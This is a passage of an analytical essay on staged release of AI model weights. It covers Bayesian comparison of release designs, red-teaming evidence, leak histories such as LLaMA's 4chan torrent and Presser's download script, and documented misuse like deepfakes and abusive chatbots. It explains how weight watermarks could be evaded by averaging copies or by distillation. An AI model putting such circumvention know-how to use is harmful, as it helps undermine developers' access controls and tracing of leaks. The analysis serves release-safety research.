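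A developer can estimate some of the missing factors from how people misused an earlier model. When Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, Civitai already held hundreds of deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion, which the company could have counted. The count would have accurately predicted that nearly all targets would be women (95% for Stable Diffusion and 97% for Flux), but it would have greatly underestimated the volume. Hawkins and colleagues found that 11% of the Stable Diffusion variants they examined on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 35% of the Flux variants. Better image quality and cheaper fine-tuning probably account for much of the difference. Researchers could have tested both during a restricted stage, but they would still have had to guess how many more people these improvements would attract.

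## The two designs compared on one worked example

Public misuse of a model is easier to estimate when the public already has a similar one, as it had Stable Diffusion before Flux. Staging by size deliberately gives the public a similar model first, while staging by audience lets skilled people examine the full model. Suppose a developer has finished a 40-billion-parameter language model and will publish it unless it finds a good reason not to. It could publish a 20-billion-parameter version to everyone and wait six months, or give the full model to 500 approved researchers for six months.

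| | Half-size model for everyone | Full model for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same at the final release | The audience | The weights |
| What changes at the final release | The size of the model | The audience |
| Does it show what the full model can do? | Only by extrapolation | Yes, up to the researchers' skill and budget |
| Does it show how many people want to misuse the model? | Partly, through misuse of a weaker model | Hardly at all |
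| Does it make defences ready? | Anyone can prepare, but against a weaker model | A few defenders can prepare against the real one |
| What happens if the stage goes wrong? | The public keeps a harmful half-size model | A leak gives everyone the full model |

Which design helps defenders more depends heavily on timing. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that giving selected defenders a head start works only if they deploy their protection before the public release and before skilled attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. Commey's baseline assumes that defenders need three months on average and attackers a little over a year. If both waiting times are random, with a constant chance of ending each day, the defenders succeed about 74% of the time in a six-month stage and about 12% of the time in a twelve-day stage like Stable Diffusion's. These figures ignore leaks.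 Defenders with only the half-size model can also start at once, and there are many more of them, but they may build something that fails on the full model, as detectors trained on the smallest GPT-2 did.

### Bayes' rule on the imaginary model

A stage either ends with an alarm, meaning that somebody finds evidence of serious misuse or danger, or stays quiet. Suppose the developer initially believes there is a 20% chance that the full model is dangerous, meaning that publishing it would cause more harm than the developer will accept. This number and the alarm rates that follow are illustrative, not estimates from real releases.

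The half-size public stage produces an alarm 10% of the time if the full model is dangerous and 2% of the time if it is safe. The 10% is low because the smaller model may lack the harmful ability, people need time to work out how to misuse it, and the developer has to notice the misuse. The researcher stage produces an alarm 60% of the time if the full model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. Researchers find more because they search hard, but some of the harms they find are ones that few members of the public would attempt.

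Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence. The easiest way to apply it is to count. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe, and the stages would sort them as follows:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-size stage, alarm | 20 | 16 | 20 of 36, or 55.6% |
| Half-size stage, quiet | 180 | 784 | 180 of 964, or 18.7% |
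| Researcher stage, alarm | 120 | 160 | 120 of 280, or 42.9% |
| Researcher stage, quiet | 80 | 640 | 80 of 720, or 11.1% |

In symbols, P(dangerous | quiet) = P(quiet | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(quiet), where the vertical bar means "given". For the researcher stage, this is 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.72, or 11.1%.

The half-size stage rarely produces an alarm, but an alarm from it is strong evidence of danger, because dangerous models set one off five times as often as safe models do, compared with three times as often in the researcher stage. The developer learns almost nothing from a quiet half-size stage, because it stays quiet for 90% of dangerous models and 98% of safe ones. A quiet researcher stage halves the odds of danger, because researchers find nothing wrong with 40% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. It would take about eight independent quiet half-size stages to lower the odds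 as much.

The same point holds for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the value of a clean result depends on the gap between the alarm rates for dangerous and safe models, not on how often the attack works. If a team can make 90% of dangerous models misbehave, but also 90% of safe ones, a failed attack tells it nothing about whether the model is safe. Kaur suggests measuring the alarm rate for dangerous models with a positive control, a reference model already known to have the harmful ability. A developer could give researchers such a model under another name. It couldn't do the same with the public, because that would mean publishing a model it knew to be dangerous.

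Kaur also warns against counting attempts that build on one another as separate trials. If 500 researchers share their results as they go, their attempts are closer to one trial than to 500, so a larger group does not automatically make a quiet stage more convincing.

### Which result would change the decision

Whether a stage is useful depends on what the developer would do without it. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are below 1 divided by L, where L is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one needlessly.

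Suppose the developer thinks releasing a dangerous model is six times as bad as a needless delay. It should then publish only if the chance of danger is below one in seven, or 14.3%. At the initial 20%, it would hold the model back. A quiet half-size stage lowers the chance to 18.7%, so the developer would still hold back, and the six months would not have changed its decision. A quiet researcher stage lowers the chance to 11.1%, so the developer would publish.

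If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should publish when the probability that the model is dangerous is below 50%. An alarm from the researcher stage, which puts the probability at 42.9%, would not stop publication, but one from the half-size stage, which puts it at 55.6%, would. Comparing expected losses for other values of L shows that the half-size stage leads to better decisions only when releasing a dangerous model is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as bad as needless delay. Treating the two mistakes as so close in severity seems strange when nobody can undo the release. Once the ratio passes eight, even a quiet researcher stage isn't enough to justify publishing. At a ratio of 100, which Kaur uses as an example, the developer would need five independent quiet researcher stages in a row, or 38 quiet half-size stages.

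The calculation leaves out harm during the stage. People might misuse the half-size model straight away, and the researchers might leak the full one.

The starting probability also matters. If the model is only slightly better than what people can already download, 2% may be more sensible than 20%. An alarm from researchers would then raise the chance of danger to only 5.8%, so the alarm would most likely be false. The forum post *Staged release* makes a similar argument about hosted models. It argues that staging matters little while each new model is a small advance and the developer's other tests and safeguards are good, but matters more once a small advance could enable a catastrophe.

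A researcher stage that finds no danger also rules out severe dangers better than mild ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats danger as a scale and gives tests a detection rate at each level. If that rate is constant, the chance of missing a dangerous model falls exponentially with its distance past the danger threshold. Suppose the 40% miss rate describes a typical dangerous model. One twice as far past the threshold would be missed 16% of the time, and one half as far past it would be missed 63% of the time. The dangerous models that remain undetected are therefore mostly the milder ones, provided the researchers tested for the right kind of danger.

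### Harm that depends on crowds

The researcher stage does better partly because the example assumes that a skilled person can demonstrate whatever makes a model dangerous. The next table changes the alarm rates for dangerous models and keeps the rates for safe ones at 2% for the half-size stage and 20% for the researcher stage.

| Assumption | Alarm rate if dangerous: half-size, researchers | Chance of danger after a quiet stage: half-size, researchers | Chance of danger after an alarm: half-size, researchers |
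|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10%, 60% | 18.7%, 11.1% | 55.6%, 42.9% |
| Harm depends on crowds | 40%, 25% | 13.3%, 19.0% | 83.3%, 23.8% |
| Half of dangerous abilities appear only above half size | 6%, 60% | 19.3%, 11.1% | 42.9%, 42.9% |
| All of them appear only above half size | 2%, 60% | 20.0%, 11.1% | 20.0%, 42.9% |

In the crowd case, the harm comes from the volume of misuse, as with deepfakes and spam, so researchers' findings do little to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. A half-size public model attracts some of the people who would misuse the full one, and the developer can watch what they do. The half-size stage therefore does better than the researcher-only stage, whether or not it reveals warning signs.

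Large numbers of users also matter because they make so many requests. A harmful answer that comes up once in 100,000 requests would probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but a million requests from the public would produce about ten such answers.

Developers can partly correct for this without a public stage. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows. When they used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that later requests resemble earlier ones and that users do not learn from failed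 attempts. Researchers' requests differ from the public's, and members of online communities learn from each other, so the forecast would be least reliable for the people the developer worries about most.

### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Staging by size also depends on the smaller model having some version of the dangerous ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, and four- and five-digit sums required the 175-billion-parameter version.

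One example shows how a small model can mislead its developers. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given a single example, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters, though not at 62 billion.

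Some techniques also work only on larger models. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion, though other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different type. A spammer might therefore try a technique on the half-size model, give up, and later find that it works on the full one.

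In the imaginary release, if the ability appears only above 20 billion parameters, dangerous and safe models look identical at half size. The alarm rate for dangerous models falls to 2%, the same as for safe ones, so the developer's estimate of the chance of danger stays at 20% with or without an alarm. If only half of all dangerous abilities behave this way, an alarm at the half-size stage means a 42.9% chance of danger, the same as an alarm from researchers. The half-size stage then has no advantage left on either result.

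It is unclear how often a jump would fall within a single doubling of size. PaLM grew almost ninefold, or a little over three doublings, between the version that failed the test and the version that passed. If the jump was equally likely to come in any of those doublings, there was roughly a one in three chance that it came in the last one, where testing a half-size release would not have revealed it.

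Some researchers also doubt that the jumps are real. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that sudden jumps come from how people score the tests, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task 0.1% of the time, one at 70% completes it 2.8% of the time, and one at 90% completes it 35% of the time. Accuracy on each step rises steadily, but the score for the whole task seems to jump.

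This objection is more encouraging for forecasting than for safety. A developer that measures the individual steps on its small models may get early warning of a dangerous capability. But someone trying to break into a computer usually needs the whole attack to work, so harm can still arrive suddenly. Wei and colleagues found that a smoother measure of performance improved in small models even while their accuracy was no better than guessing. However, this did not tell them at what size accuracy would jump, and accuracy also jumped on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offers another explanation. As models grow, they can get worse at easy questions while getting better at hard ones, so average performance stays flat until performance on the easy questions recovers.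 Wu and Lo's method tracks the two groups separately to predict where the jump will come.

The problem also affects the proposal in *Position* (2025) to require leading developers to publish a small "analog" of each frontier model one to three months after deploying the original. Outside researchers could study the analog freely, but the original might have abilities that the analog lacks.

The imaginary developer can best protect against unexpected jumps by testing the full model before publishing anything, though such tests again cover only the abilities that somebody lists. Wei and colleagues note that models are not explicitly trained on emergent tasks, and that people probably do not know everything these models can do.

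### Releasing both ways at once

The developer could publish the half-size model and give the full one to researchers during the same six months, as Meta did with OPT. If the two stages miss dangers independently, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 10.3% when neither produces an alarm, is about 40% when only one does, and rises to 78.9% when both do.

A quiet public stage adds little here, since the quiet researcher stage had already lowered the chance of danger to 11.1%. It adds more if the developer doesn't know what kind of danger to expect. Suppose half of all dangerous models are dangerous because of what experts can do with them and half because of what crowds can do with them, with the alarm rates used above. The chance of danger would be 16.1% after a quiet half-size stage alone, 15.2% after a quiet researcher stage alone, and 11.4% if both are quiet, because each stage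 catches some dangerous models that the other misses.

Combining the designs can also show why misuse changes between one stage and the next, as long as the researchers test both sizes. Liang and colleagues recommend that each stage broaden either what the developer releases or who receives it. Changing only one of these at a time makes it possible to tell their effects apart. For example, the developer might measure how often people succeed in writing a phishing email that gets past a spam filter:

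| | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Half-size model | 10% | 4% |
| Full model | 30% | Unknown before release |

The same researchers succeed 10% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the full model, so the increase comes from the model. The public succeeds only 4% of the time with the smaller model, and since the researchers used that model too, the difference comes from the people. If the full model triples everyone's success rate, the public's will be about 12%.

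Neither the GPT-2 release nor the OPT release produced a complete set of comparisons like this. The Cornell study of GPT-2 isolated the effect of size, but nobody measured how much better experts were than the public at misusing the same version. Meta collected neither comparison for OPT. The public's success rate is the hardest number to get, because people who download weights do not report their attempts. A developer could pay ordinary people to try the task, though they might try less hard than someone who stood to profit.

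The 12% could still be wrong. A better model may help beginners more than experts, because it does the parts that used to take skill. The public's success rate might then approach the researchers' 30%. The 12% could also be wrong if an ability appears only in the full model, since the half-size comparison would not show it.

The developer also could not tell from the success rate how many people will try. If the public made 1,000 attempts with the half-size model, about 40 succeeded. At a 12% success rate, 1,000 attempts with the full model would produce 120 successes, but if the better model attracted five times as many attempts, there would be 600. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) makes the general point that nobody can fully anticipate, before a model is deployed, how it will interact with a complex environment. In a combined release, nobody outside the approved group uses the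 full model until the day everyone can download it.

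## How weights leak from the restricted stage

A developer can keep the full model from the public during a restricted stage only if nobody in the approved group passes the files on. Each approved researcher holds a complete copy, so if one of 668 recipients posts the files online, the public can get the model even if the other 667 followed the rules.

Leakers have often used BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so copies of the weights can keep spreading after the first person to share them disconnects. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they host. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

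### A simple model of survival

Suppose each of n holders has a small chance r of leaking the weights on any given day, and that the holders act independently. One holder gets through one day without leaking with probability 1 − r. All n holders get through t days with probability (1 − r)^(nt). When r is small, this is very close to:

P(no leak after t days) ≈ e^(−nrt)

Half of all such stages will have leaked after ln 2 ÷ (nr) days, or about 0.693 ÷ (nr).

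Nobody has measured r. The table uses an assumed value of 1 in 100,000, which means about one holder in 275 would leak the weights within a year.

| Holders | Median time to a leak | Chance of lasting 12 days | Chance of lasting six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47 years | 99.95% | 99% |
| 668 | 104 days | 92% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 69 days | 89% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 30% | Practically zero |

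The imaginary developer with 500 researchers and a six-month stage would have about a 40% chance of avoiding a leak. Doubling the number of holders reduces this chance as much as doubling the length of the stage, so a developer will struggle to have both a large group and a long stage without a leak. This makes it hard to learn about public misuse from a large restricted group. Showing that misuse is rare would take a group of 100,000, which at the assumed rate would have a 50% chance of leaking the weights within 17 hours.

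The results depend heavily on r. If the true rate were ten times higher, the median time to a leak with 668 holders would be about 10 days instead of 104.

The formula also leaves out several things, including theft by outsiders. An outsider can break into a researcher's computer and take the weights without the researcher's help. The developer's own computers can also be broken into, however few people the developer approves.

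The formula also treats all holders as equally likely to leak. Suppose instead that one approved person in 1,000 would leak the weights within days and nobody else ever would. A group of 668 would then have a 51% chance of containing no leaker, in which case it could hold the weights indefinitely. If a month passed without a leak, the weights would probably be safe with that group, but the formula would still give the same daily risk as on the first day.

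Holders do not act independently. Researchers may copy the weights from one another, so the real number of holders, n, grows without the developer knowing. Solaiman notes that researchers tend to share within the same circles, and that they can give someone access by sharing a screen or password as well as by sending files. People may also feel freer to pass a model on if they know others are doing so.

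### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

The weights of Stable Diffusion leaked between the research release on 10 August 2022 and the public release on 22 August. ActuIA reports that people on 4chan, an anonymous discussion forum, used the leaked model to make pictures of naked celebrities and pornographic scenes.

Sources date the leak differently. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* gives 17 August, based on a single news article. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the "initial hosted release". The two sources agree if the hosted test opened around 5 August. The test must have started before the research release on 10 August, because Stability AI was already describing its results by then. Counting 12 days from 10 August would also give 22 August, when the weights became public anyway. Alternatively, 17 August may be the day of the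 deepfakes, with the leak slightly earlier. The leak probably happened about a week into the restricted stage.

In that week or so, Stability AI could see how people outside the approved group used the model when nobody was checking, which it could not learn from its approved researchers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the beta test apparently did not include attempts to produce sexual images of people without their consent. But the leak did not reveal how far the problem would spread. In September 2022, researchers released DreamBooth, a technique that teaches an image generator a new subject from three to five pictures. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, advances like this widened the potential targets from public figures to anyone with a few photographs online.

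### LLaMA, February and March 2023

Meta began taking applications for LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and the weights were on 4chan within a week. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates the 4chan link to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* says a user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest versions at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. Time zones do not explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in the United States, but the two articles may describe different posts.

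The user posted the torrent (the small file that starts a BitTorrent download) in a thread for people who wanted to try the latest chatbots. Somebody then proposed adding it to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, as a way to save the company bandwidth, and included a link to Meta's application form.

The best account of the next few days comes from Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn. He started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. The files that had already arrived included a working download link, which Meta had apparently sent to the person who leaked the model. The link fetched the weights directly from Meta's servers, so Presser published a script that used it. According to his notes, the script downloaded all four sizes, 219 gigabytes in total, in 98 minutes.

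Meta shut off the link about two hours after Presser shared it. In 90 minutes, he copied everything to a storage service that does not charge for downloads and pointed the script there. He assumed thousands of people then used it.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still believed in its release strategy. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face did. On 20 March it filed a copyright complaint about a GitHub page with a script that downloaded LLaMA from a mirror, and GitHub took the page down the next day. By then the torrent had been circulating for more than two weeks.

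### Other cases up to 2026

Stability AI had a similar leak a year after its first. In June 2023 it offered researchers SDXL 0.9, a larger image generator, under a research licence. Copies were circulating by early July, about three weeks before the company published version 1.0.

In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed a few days later that it was an old Mistral model, which an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked. Mistral had chosen the customer but probably not the employee, which shows why a count of approved organisations understates how many people hold the weights.

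Llama 3.1 405B appeared as a torrent about a day before Meta published it in July 2024. The leak did little damage to Meta's plans, since the company was about to release the same files to everyone, but it shows that a download of roughly 800 gigabytes does not deter people.

It is not always clear who has the right to release a model. Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI asked for its removal and later withdrew the request. Hugging Face said in *Legal issue(s)* that it did not know what agreements the two companies had, and flagged the page as possibly subject to disputed rights. When several organisations make a model together, any of them could release it early, and they may disagree about whether the release was a leak.

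| Model | Approved people got access | Weights spread more widely | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10 August 2022 | About 17 August 2022 | 22 August 2022 |
| LLaMA | From 24 February 2023 | 2 or 3 March 2023 | None planned |
| SDXL 0.9 | June 2023 | Early July 2023 | Version 1.0 on 26 July 2023 |
| Mistral's early-access model | Before 2024 | Late January 2024 | None planned |
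| Llama 3.1 405B | No research stage announced | 22 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 |

These are only the leaks that became public. If a holder quietly passed the weights to a criminal group or a foreign government, there would be no public torrent to reveal it, so the real number of leaks may be higher.

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The reports concerned access to the hosted model, not a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still close the accounts involved. A security professional told Fortune (2026) that if members of an online forum could get in, China must already have done so, but this was a guess.

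### Why OPT-175B apparently did not leak

Meta gave OPT-175B to hundreds of organisations in 2022, and there is no sign that it leaked widely. The best evidence is that ten months later, Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the LLaMA leak the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had reached the public. Researchers may still have passed OPT-175B to colleagues without anybody noticing.

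Luck could explain why OPT-175B did not leak before LLaMA did. If 668 entities held it from 26 July 2022 until LLaMA leaked 220 days later, they had a 23% chance of avoiding a leak at the assumed rate of 1 per 100,000 holder-days. But at that rate, the 1,000 people who held Stable Diffusion would have had only about a 7% chance of leaking it within seven days, as happened. That leak suggests a rate closer to 1 per 7,000 holder-days, at which OPT-175B should have leaked about 21 times. These estimates are rough, since a single leak is weak evidence of a rate and some approved organisations may never have downloaded OPT-175B. Still, the rate more likely varies from model to model.

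Hardware is an obvious reason for the difference. Hobbyists could run Stable Diffusion at home, but few laboratories could run OPT-175B. A leaked copy of OPT-175B would have been useless to nearly everyone on 4chan, so a leaker would have had little reason to take the risk.

LLaMA is a problem for this explanation. Presser says that the largest version usually needed eight high-end processors, yet according to Analytics India Magazine it was in the first torrent. By 5 March, a user had reported running it on a single rented processor for about $1.50 an hour by storing each weight in 8 bits. In that format, OPT-175B would take up about 175 gigabytes and need at least three of the same 80-gigabyte processors, which would have cost several dollars an hour to rent. That price would have deterred hobbyists but not a determined spammer. Llama 3.1 405B leaked even though it was harder still to run.

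Demand seems to explain more. The smallest LLaMA could run on a home computer with some adjustment, so many people wanted the package even if they could not use all of it. LLaMA also arrived three months after ChatGPT, when thousands of hobbyists were looking for a chatbot of their own. OPT-175B had appeared before that surge, and anyone could download its smaller versions, whereas Meta had not published LLaMA in any size. If this is right, publishing a model's smaller versions makes a restricted release of the largest one safer, because outsiders have less reason to want a leak.

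### Licences and personal download links

The licence for researchers who received Stable Diffusion barred them from distributing the weights "directly or indirectly" without the authors' explicit consent. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced it with the public licence on 22 August, and the record of that change preserves the old text. The research licence was stricter than Meta's licence for LLaMA, which allowed some redistribution. Both models leaked within about a week, so the stricter wording did not visibly help.

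A licence mainly deters people who expect the developer to identify them and enforce it. It does not bind a stranger who downloads the weights from a torrent and never agreed to its terms, although copyright may still apply. Solaiman adds that enforcement can take a developer a lot of time and money.

Personal download links make it easier to identify the source of a leak. Meta apparently generated a separate link for each approved applicant, and Presser thought the company could match the link in the torrent to an account. Analytics India Magazine describes the identifier as part of the leaked model, but Presser's description suggests that it was in a download script the leaker had shared with the weights. Tracing a leak through a script is much less reliable than through the model itself, because the leaker could have deleted the script.

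Even a correct match identifies only an account, so it is a good starting point for an investigation but weak evidence of who is to blame. Somebody could have stolen the link, or the approved researcher could have shared the files with a colleague who then leaked them.

### Watermarks that identify the leaked copy

To trace a more careful leaker, a developer needs to put the identifier into the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues describe several kinds of watermark:

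- **Marks added while the model generates text:** The software that picks each word leaves a statistical pattern in the output. Anyone running the model can switch this software off, so it is of little use against leaks.
- **Unusual behaviour trained into the model:** The model gives a particular response to a secret prompt. The developer can check for it even if the leaked copy is behind a website and the weights are out of reach.
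- **Small changes spread across the weights:** The developer adds a secret pattern of noise and looks for it in the leaked file.

A mark can identify the leaker only if it is different for each recipient. Solaiman notes that many methods verify who owns a model but not who is using it. Casper and colleagues also describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Such a test could show that a leaked model was derived from the developer's, but not whose copy leaked if every recipient had received identical files.

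The method based on noise shows why a mark can survive a fair amount of modification. Suppose the developer slightly raises or lowers a million of the weights, using a different secret pattern for each recipient. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights and compares the differences with each recipient's pattern. Fine-tuning and rounding also change the weights, but if those changes have nothing to do with the secret pattern, they mostly cancel out over a million weights. The strength of the match, measured in standard deviations, is about:

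z = (a ÷ b) × √m

Here a is the size of the mark, b is the typical size of the later changes and m is the number of marked weights. If the mark is only 1% as large as the later changes, z is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. An innocent recipient's pattern would almost never match that well by chance.

This calculation is idealised and assumes that the leaker does not try to remove the mark. Several recipients could average their copies, which shrinks each person's mark in proportion to the number of copies. With two copies, z falls to 5 for each of them, and with three it falls to 3.3. A developer with 668 recipients would probably want a z of at least 4 before accusing anyone, because even at that threshold there is about a 2% chance that some innocent recipient matches by luck. Three people working together might therefore avoid being identified. Someone could also train a new model on the leaked model's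 answers, and the new model would not contain the marked weights.

A larger mark would be harder to remove but easier for leakers to notice, and it might make the model worse. Casper and colleagues report that surveys of the field still treat this trade-off as an open problem, and Solaiman notes that many methods for protecting ownership do not withstand attacks on the model. Marks are therefore a reasonable defence against a careless employee who uploads the weights, perhaps after rounding them to make the file smaller, but not a reliable one against a skilled person who expects to find a mark.

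The Mistral leak was a careless one. Mensch said that the leaked copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to save space. Mistral may have added the watermark after rounding, so this does not prove that the watermark survived it. Mensch did not say whether the company used the watermark to find the customer.

Tracing deters people only if they expect consequences, and developers have been reluctant to impose them in public. Analytics India Magazine noted that Meta had taken no visible action against the LLaMA leaker in the first few days, despite the identifier. Presser thought Meta would damage its reputation among researchers if it went after people for using a model it had advertised as open. Mensch responded publicly to the Miqu upload by suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

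## What happened after LLaMA leaked

After LLaMA leaked in early March 2023, anyone could download a model that Meta had meant only for researchers. The leak created a public stage that Meta had not planned, which lasted about four and a half months, until Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July.

The leak was not very surprising given the size of the restricted group. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company. If all of them had the weights from the first day, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking them on any given day, the chance of a leak within a week was about one in four.

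### Forecasts from the first week

Many people expected a wave of fraud. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, who told people to prepare for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". According to CyberScoop, making LLaMA do more harmful things would take a fair amount of skill, but people could easily use it for spam or disinformation. Jack Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that every widely distributed model added another chance that somebody would discover a dangerous ability nobody had found yet.

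Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, doubted that the wave would come. Ten days after Meta announced LLaMA, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, pointed out that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years. They knew of no documented case of anyone using one maliciously, apart from a research study. They argued that lies are already cheap to produce, so a machine that writes them more cheaply removes no real obstacle. Spammers probably also struggle less with writing emails than with finding the few people who will fall for them. (They later added that an expert on Nigerian scammers disputed the paper behind this second point.)

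They also proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious misuse after a few months. This commitment was useful because they specified in advance what evidence would count.

### From raw model to chatbot in under two weeks

At first LLaMA was of little use to most people. It could continue text but hadn't been trained to hold a conversation, and running it took good hardware and some expertise. On 6 March, Presser told The Verge that somebody would probably turn it into a personal ChatGPT within two years, in an interview he later posted under the name shawwn.

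A Stanford team came close to this a week later. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe how they fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions:

1. They started with 175 examples of instructions and answers that people had written.
2. They used these to prompt text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model, to write 52,000 more, which cost less than $500.
3. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the result for three hours on eight rented processors, which cost less than $100.

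The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The result shows that anyone with LLaMA's weights could get a passable chatbot for very little money, but the test was small and covered everyday tasks such as writing emails, so it does not show that the two models were equally capable.

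Other people made the model run on cheaper machines. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, recorded the progress over a few days in March. A program called llama.cpp ran the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory, taking ten seconds per token. The model fit because llama.cpp stored each of its 7 billion weights in 4 bits, for a total of about 3.5 gigabytes. The next day somebody released a tool that installed and started LLaMA with two commands. By 14 March an old Pixel 5 phone could produce a token every second.

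### What needed the leak and what did not

Taori and colleagues followed Meta's licence by prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. They offered the public a hosted demonstration with a content filter and watermarked output, but later took it down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacy. They also published their training data and method, so people with leaked copies of LLaMA only had to repeat the $100 fine-tuning step to reproduce Alpaca. They argued that the recipe was so simple that publishing the data and code added little risk.

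According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a software engineer and 4chan user named Alfredo Ortega put LLaMA on Discord as a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, and users prompted it to write hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, this misuse did not depend on the leak, and the application process had not prevented it.

| What happened | Could it have happened without the leak? |
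|---|---|
| Stanford trained Alpaca and published the method | Yes, under the research licence |
| Users prompted BasedGPT to write hate speech | Yes, if Ortega's account is right |
| Programmers wrote software to run LLaMA on small computers | Probably, since approved researchers could have written it |
| Large numbers of hobbyists ran LLaMA at home | No |
| People built sexual chatbots from modified versions of Alpaca | Probably not on the same scale |

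### The misuse that came to light

Sexual chatbots are among the best-documented misuses of LLaMA from 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* records a *Washington Post* report about "Allie", a chatbot that allegedly acted out scenarios of rape and abuse. People on YouTube taught others to build such bots, some with a model derived from Alpaca. A Meta spokeswoman said somebody had obtained that model and released it outside the company's approval process. The forecasts of spam, phishing and disinformation had not included this use, just as OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of the role-play it found on GPT-3.

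Fortune later interviewed 18 developers and founders about the market for uncensored AI companions, and concluded that OpenAI had started it and Meta's release of Llama had accelerated its growth. One site offered more than 500 role-play scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children.

The evidence on fraud is thinner. *Malla* (2024) examined nine underground marketplaces and forums for criminal services built on language models. It covered 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023, including seven months after the leak, and collected 13,353 listings. It identified 14 services, obtained samples of nine, and traced one of them, FreedomGPT, to an uncensored version of Llama 2. A criminal market existed, but the service traced in the study used a model that Meta had published deliberately.

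Disinformation took longer to appear. In September 2025, Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks online threats, reported that a Russian influence network called CopyCop was probably writing articles with two uncensored versions of Llama 3, which it ran itself. Running its own models protected the network from losing access if a host closed its account. But this was two and a half years after the leak and involved a much newer model. Few people had a reason to use the leaked files once Llama 2 became available in July 2023, so it is hard to blame the leak for anything that happened later.

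These sources describe no surge of spam or phishing from LLaMA in the months after the leak, so the sceptics did fairly well by the standard Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. But that test was weaker than it looked, because it relied on somebody noticing any misuse.

### Why few reports meant little

Matt Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapoor, asked them whether malicious use might be harder to detect, and whether anyone would ever find out about it. He compared the problem to counting wildlife, where biologists adjust for species that are hard to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that software recognises machine-written text fairly well in bulk, even if it often gets single messages wrong, and that evading detection might cost more than writing by hand.

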